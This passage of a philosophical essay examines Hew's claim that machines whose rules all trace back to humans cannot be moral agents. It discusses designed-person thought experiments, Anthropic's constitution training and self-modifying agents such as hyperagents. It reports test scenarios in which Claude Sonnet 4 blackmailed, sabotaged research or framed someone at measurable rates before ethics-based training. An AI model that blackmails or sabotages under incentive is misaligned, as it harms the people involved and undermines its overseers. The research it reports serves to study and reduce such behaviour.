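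The test directly conflicts with Hew's view, because a robot could pass it even if humans had supplied all its rules. The objective alone is compatible with his view, because an ultimate objective can be a very distant one. Hew replies that anyone who relies on such a test has to explain why the robot is responsible and not its programmer. He also thinks the test may be open to John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese answers by following instructions.

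In 2005, Allen, Smit and Wallach gave up the Moral Turing Test as a criterion of genuine moral agency because the Turing Test itself was so controversial. Their position since then has conflicted much less directly with Hew's.

### Does it matter that the principles are borrowed?

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, went further than most by writing working programs. In *Machine Ethics*, they describe the aim as machines that behave responsibly "through their own ethical decision making". Their program MedEthEx combines a set of duties with what it learns from experts' judgements about cases. It can advise a doctor on how to weigh a patient's privacy against the duty of care.

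Hew denies that the Andersons' machines are moral agents, however well they perform, because people imposed the algorithms on them. Thomas Powers had recognised that if programmers simply gave a machine its moral laws, the result would be human ethics operating through a tool. His Kantian program was meant to generate its own maxims, but it would still have needed a programmer's rules for accepting them, so Hew rules it out too.

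The program's principles come from other people, which is a good reason to deny it credit for them but not to deny that it acts on them. A judge applies laws that other people wrote. In a hard case she has to work out which laws are relevant and what they require, and we don't say that the legislature decided the case through her. Hew can reply that the judge helped to supply her own rules and the program didn't. His objection is then that the program contributed nothing to the chains of suppliers behind its rules. It can't be that the rules are borrowed, because the judge's are too. The program's lack of contribution affects who deserves credit for a decision, but Moor's claim is about how the machine reaches it.

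A better objection to Moor's word "from" is that a program that weighs duties because its programmers entered them would have weighed a list of vices in the same way. Someone who acts from honesty, by contrast, usually thinks that honesty is worth caring about, and could come to reject it. Moor can meet this objection only by claiming something modest, that ethical principles help to produce the machine's decisions and that the machine can cite them in a sensible justification. This claim is still interesting, partly because researchers can test it.

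### A language model trained on reasons

Anthropic trains its language model Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe it as a 20,000-word account of Claude's values, character and ethical framework. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic wants the model, among other things, to be honest, avoid harmful actions and not undermine appropriate human oversight.

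Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tested what kind of training makes a model behave well when it has an incentive to misbehave. They used three fictional situations in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the examples also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

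They got the same result from a much smaller dataset that looked quite different, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Claude drafted the answers and then rewrote them to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models trained on temptations.

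In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

This model learned from conversations about other people's problems, then behaved better when it had tools and faced a temptation itself. It also learned more from examples that gave reasons than from examples that only showed the right action. This is fairly good evidence for explicit ethical agency in Moor's sense, unlike a cash machine's fixed responses to fixed situations.

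The evidence that the model acts *from* its principles is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model gives the user, which may not be what produced its decision. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, which suggests that the training hadn't fully worked.

None of this affects Hew's criterion, which doesn't depend on how well a machine behaves. People at Anthropic wrote the constitution and designed the training. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice that the researchers then used to train Claude Sonnet 4, which looks a little like Hew's loop. But the version that wrote the advice already had its rules from earlier training, and the advice changed a later version. The chain from the new version goes back through the old one to the people who trained it, so it is longer than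 usual but still ends in outside humans.

### Measuring moral competence

Researchers who study language models usually discuss moral competence rather than moral agency, and they define it in several ways. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act "in accordance with moral principles", which sounds like the weaker side of Moor's distinction. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines it as producing acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons, which is closer to acting from ethics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a strong sense that includes responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack competence in that sense. Hew's criterion applies only to the strong sense.

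Moor thought the most serious obstacle to ethical robots was that computers lacked common sense. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give some idea of how much has changed. They used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics, or lists of points that a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had scored models' discussions of the dilemmas against these rubrics. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics themselves, as the philosophers had.

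On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. The same models' open-ended answers scored 68.2% to 71.9%. In a separate comparison of 11 models, the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' rubrics.

These results show that the models know a great deal about what matters morally, but they are less informative about judgement. Four much smaller models captured 81.2% to 86.2% of the philosophers' points, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their open-ended answers scored below 60%. A test on which small models do about as well as large ones probably measures knowledge that nearly all models pick up in training. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, while an open-ended answer shows whether it can organise that knowledge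 into a reasonable argument. They also cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

Whoever writes up the dilemmas has also already decided which facts to include. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, argues that noticing those facts is the hard part. Suppose a healthcare robot has to decide whether to alert a patient's family. The answer depends partly on how overbearing the family is, which can show in a tone of voice or in how often they visit. Graff doubts that programmers could write rules for all such cues, or that a machine that doesn't share human life would learn the right lessons from examples. He thinks machines could still do well in restricted areas where such sensitivity matters less, which might include some of the work Moor imagined for his disaster-relief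 robot.

Overcoming all these difficulties wouldn't by itself make a machine deserve praise, and the same is true of people. A philosopher can write an excellent rubric for a dilemma and then behave badly when she faces it herself. Her moral competence doesn't make her conduct praiseworthy, and it may make her more blameworthy because she knew better.

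## Designed persons and self-rewriting machines as tests of Hew's assumptions

Hew's criterion depends only on where a machine's rules came from, not on how well the machine handles moral questions. This assumes that an agent's origin can determine whether it deserves praise. One way to test the assumption is to compare agents that differ only in origin.

### A man designed in full

The philosopher Alfred Mele has a suitable case, which *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) discusses at length. Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom, and knows enough physics to predict what the resulting man, Ernie, will do thirty years later. In one version she plans everything he ever does. Ernie grows up to reason well and act on his own judgement. Suppose human engineers do Diana's job instead, and an ordinary couple happens to have a son who is identical to Ernie and lives exactly the same life.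 If the son deserves blame for a theft, does Ernie deserve it too?

On structural accounts of responsibility, he does, because only an agent's present capacities matter. Harry Frankfurt looks at whether a person's desires fit together, so that the person acts on desires they want to have. Others look at whether the person can recognise and respond to reasons. Ernie and the son are alike in both respects.

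Historical accounts add a condition about how the agent came to be that way. The usual argument for them uses another of Mele's cases. Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth cares about many other things, for reasons she has thought through. Their dean hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values, and afterwards Beth works just as hard, enjoys it and approves of her new life on reflection. Many people think Ann is responsible for how she lives and Beth isn't, although nothing in their present psychology distinguishes them.

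Ernie may not be like Beth, because Beth's brainwashers overrode values she already had, whereas Ernie's engineers had nothing to override. John Martin Fischer, who defends a historical account, thinks a designed man's ways of reasoning are still his own. But if neuroscientists program a man to be selfish and he later commits murder, it seems irrelevant to Derk Pereboom whether they programmed him seconds before the murder or at the start of his life.

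Hew doesn't discuss designed people, so we have to apply his criterion to them ourselves. He says an adult in her right mind is among her own suppliers. If this is true of Ernie, then humans can design an agent from scratch without ruling out moral agency, and Hew needs to explain why a machine with the same abilities couldn't also be among its own suppliers. If it isn't true of Ernie, the criterion rules him out as a moral agent but not his exact double. The first option seems better, because Ernie knew he was stealing and could have responded to reasons not to, and it would be strange to excuse him for something that happened before he was born.

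### Are designed machines like Beth?

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), argue that robots are in Beth's position. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They think the robot still wouldn't be responsible, because other agents engineered those capacities. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on finding a capacity that robots lack, which engineers might later add.

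The argument uses Mele's idea of a compelled attitude, one that the agent can't shed and didn't arrange to have. A robot that learns by reinforcement needs a reward function, a rule that scores its results, before it can learn anything. Hakli and Mäkelä treat this function as a kind of basic desire. Engineers choose it, the robot can't get rid of it, and it steers everything the robot learns. So learning doesn't free the robot from its designers, even if they can't predict what it will do. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a mercenary whose tyrannical father raised him to be a soldier. After some years he grows uncomfortable with killing, gives up nearly all his values and becomes a peace activist.

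The mercenary doesn't shed everything, though. He changed because killing made him uncomfortable, and presumably he never chose to be capable of that discomfort. Gudmunsen points out that humans have no choice about craving sugar and salt. Hakli and Mäkelä can't dismiss such cases by attributing them to evolution, because they say the source of a compelled attitude needn't be an agent. They do say that the *kind* of determination matters, not determination as such. That principle is reasonable, but they don't explain what makes a reward function the wrong kind and an inborn craving the right kind.

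In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, although some theories make responsible agents much harder to design. On a structural account, engineers would only have to build the right capacities.

In his 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen defends a stricter, historical condition. An agent isn't responsible for an action if the action's "causal source" is something another agent did. The causal source is whichever earlier factor has the strongest and most reliable connection with the action. If you decide to go home and then go, the source is normally your decision, but not if a determined kidnapper would have taken you there anyway. Gudmunsen thinks all existing designed systems fail this test, since their designers' choices are the source of most of what they do. A machine that evolved might pass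 if natural selection had shaped its behaviour more than the designer had.

Hew would rule out even that machine if a programmer had written the rules for growth and selection. He asks who ultimately supplied the rules, while Gudmunsen asks how much that person controlled the result. Gudmunsen's question seems closer to what we care about when we praise or blame people. But his answer oddly implies that Beth would be responsible for her new life if her new values had come from a freak electrical field instead of the dean's brainwashers. Gudmunsen accepts this, but many people who feel that Beth was wronged will feel that she isn't responsible in either case.

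### "Human"

The criterion excludes a system only if all its chains end in outside *humans*. If we trace an adult's rules back through the mechanisms by which she learns, we reach evolution, which shaped those mechanisms and isn't human. Her parents passed on the genes, but Gudmunsen describes parents as merely a conduit for the processes that determine a child's genetic make-up. So this chain never reaches a human who supplied the rules, and the criterion doesn't exclude her, even without Hew's claim that she is among her own suppliers.

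A case that isn't in Hew's paper tests whether this difference matters morally. Two robots run the same learning program. A programmer wrote one copy, and the other arose by an extremely unlikely accident when lightning scrambled a computer's memory. Hew's criterion rules out the first robot but not the second, although they will always behave identically. It wouldn't rule out a robot built by Martians either. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines an English-speaking extraterrestrial called TJ and asks whether our view of TJ should change if we learned that TJ was born, designed in a lab or conjured up by a magician. Hew's criterion could rule TJ out only if humans were involved.

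Hew could handle the Martian case by replacing "human" with "agent". This would also fit his own advice that conditions for moral agency should not depend on whether a human or a machine meets them. Otherwise, he says, we might set a condition that requires a human and then conclude that only humans can meet it.

The lightning case is harder to fix. Two people who plan a robbery together can each be fully to blame, so blaming one person doesn't necessarily reduce the other's blame. Our ability to blame a designer is one reason to treat a designer differently from lightning, but a designer's guilt doesn't automatically make the designed agent innocent.

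A better reason is that designers can aim at particular results. An engineer will keep changing a machine's design until it does what the engineer wants, whereas evolution involves no plan for what a particular person will do. This is a good reason to doubt that Ernie is responsible if his makers planned his whole life, but a much weaker reason to excuse a machine whose makers had little idea what it would do. Hew's criterion treats the two cases alike.

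### "Entirely"

Hew's definition leaves open what counts as a supplier. This matters because a machine escapes the criterion if even one of its chains doesn't end in an outside human.

If a program learns to forecast rain from decades of weather records, its rules depend on what the atmosphere did. If the atmosphere counts as a supplier of those rules, then one of the program's chains of suppliers runs back through the history of the planet without reaching a human, and the program escapes Hew's argument. The same would be true of almost anything else that learns from nature, and perhaps even of a mousetrap whose maker set the trigger's threshold by weighing mice.

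Hew would presumably reply that data aren't rules. The atmosphere produced the measurements, and a procedure that somebody wrote turned them into rules. But he also says that if humans train a neural network, its rules come from an external human, and much of training is providing data. He could say that the humans count as supplying the rules because they chose the data and the procedure, which is consistent and keeps the forecasting program within the criterion.

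However, it means that people can "supply" rules that they don't know and couldn't have written. The people who trained the forecasting program may not know which patterns it relies on. They are still the right people to ask about its failures, but Hew's conclusion that they deserve *all* the praise or blame for what it does is less obvious.

### "External"

Hew splits a learning machine into a changeable part, S, and a fixed part, S′, but treats an adult human as a single system. He doesn't say why we should divide up the machine but not the person.

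We could easily divide the person into her habits, beliefs and values (S) and the mechanisms in her brain that change them in response to experience (S′). She can learn to study more effectively or go to therapy, but both rely on S′, which, as far as we know, she can't rewrite from scratch. Her chain then goes from S to S′ to evolution and contains no loop. We could just as easily treat the machine as undivided. A chess program that improves by playing against itself would then be a single system that supplies some of its own rules, and the criterion wouldn't rule it out.

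Hew might answer that people can reflect on their values and reject them. He does see a similarity between his view and that of the philosopher Benjamin Matheson, who thinks that an artificial agent can be responsible only if it can overcome the effects of its programming. This requirement is plausible, but it concerns what an agent can do now, so it belongs to a structural account. If Hew relied on it, his argument would no longer depend on the chain of suppliers.

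If we divide people and machines in the same way, the only difference between them is that evolution produced people and humans designed the machines. Hew's criterion then depends entirely on that difference, which he doesn't defend.

### Programs that edit the editor

Hew's other claim, about technology, no longer holds. He wrote in 2014 that in every self-modifying program to date, the section that did the modifying stayed as a programmer had written it.

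The idea of a program that rewrites all of itself was already familiar to computer scientists. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that building one was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that replaces proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent, a program that calls a language model to write software. The agent edits its own code to produce a new version, which the system tests on programming tasks. Working versions go into an archive, from which the system picks the agents that will produce the next versions. Scores on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks, rose from 14% to 31%.

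The agents in this system change the code they use to make changes, but the part that analyzes past results and generates instructions on what to improve stays as the researchers wrote it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that part editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent was very simple, and its main instruction was to modify any part of the code.

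After 100 rounds, the best hyperagents predicted with 71% accuracy whether a conference had accepted a paper. The starting program scored zero, mainly because its answers were in the wrong format. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the meta agent from changing, the median score stayed at zero.

They also tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other programs. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and gave them 50 rounds to produce a program that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from zero to 63%. It reached 62% when only the meta agent was transferred and 10% when only the task agent was. So the useful changes were in the meta agent, the part that supplies the rules, which Hew had expected to stay fixed. The hyperagents' additions included a tool for tracking performance and a memory of what had gone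 wrong in earlier rounds.

People still fixed a great deal:

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code that performs the task | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |

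The rule for choosing parents shows how much influence the fixed parts have. If a hyperagent's score is α, the average of the three best scores so far is m, and it has already produced c working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + c).

A hyperagent that scores 0.1 above m has a weight of about 0.73 if it has no offspring, but 0.18 if it has three. The researchers chose this formula and what α measures, so they decided what counts as an improvement.

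### Do these systems escape?

The answer depends on whether successive versions count as one system. A hyperagent writes a modified copy of itself instead of editing itself in place. If each copy is a new system, the chain runs from the latest version through its ancestors to the program the researchers wrote, in at most 100 steps, and the criterion rules the hyperagent out.

But Hew doesn't count this way when he discusses people. If we counted a woman today and the same woman last year as different systems, her chain would run back to a newborn baby, and the loop that Hew relies on would disappear. In his example of a machine that builds a second machine, which then rewrites the first one's rules beyond recognition, he still treats the first as the same machine. If we count a line of hyperagents the same way, it is one system that rewrites its own rule-supplying mechanism. One of its chains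 never ends, so on a literal reading of the criterion it escapes. The case for the Darwin Gödel Machine is weaker, because its agents rewrite the code that carries out the changes but can't change the procedure for choosing what to improve.

Neither system meets the stronger condition in Hew's conclusion, that the modifications *erase* the rules and mechanisms that humans supplied. A hyperagent could replace every line of its original code and still depend on the same language model, tests and scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats control over open-ended improvement as a separate challenge because the process can degenerate. Zhang and colleagues say that fixing the outer parts makes their experiments more stable and safer, and they report early results in which hyperagents also changed how parents are chosen. Some parts therefore stay fixed because researchers prefer it,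 so Hew's forecast now depends on their choices as well as on what is technically possible.

In the robotics experiments, a real chain of machines supplies rules to other machines. A hyperagent writes a reward function, and a learning algorithm uses it to train a simulated four-legged robot. The hyperagents developed on a task in which the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward function for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Their robots nearly always learned to jump, while a rival system's robots often just stood tall. Earlier meta agents had rewritten the meta agent that wrote the task agent, and the task agent wrote the reward function that gave the robot its rules.

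If Hew's criterion doesn't rule out the hyperagent, it doesn't rule out the robot either, because the robot's chain runs into the same loop. Yet the robot deserves no more moral praise for jumping than a mousetrap does for catching a mouse. Hew offers only a necessary condition, so this doesn't refute him. But it shows how little a machine gains by meeting that condition, since it can have such a loop without understanding what it is doing or caring whether it is right.

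Semler doesn't think moral agency requires consciousness, but she argues that existing AI systems fail to meet other requirements. They have no mental states, so they can't act intentionally, and they show only minimal moral competence. The objection about competence may have weakened since January 2025, given how well newer models identify the considerations that matter in a moral dilemma. A program that rewrites its own code to get a higher test score still doesn't answer the objection about mental states, which doesn't depend on test scores.
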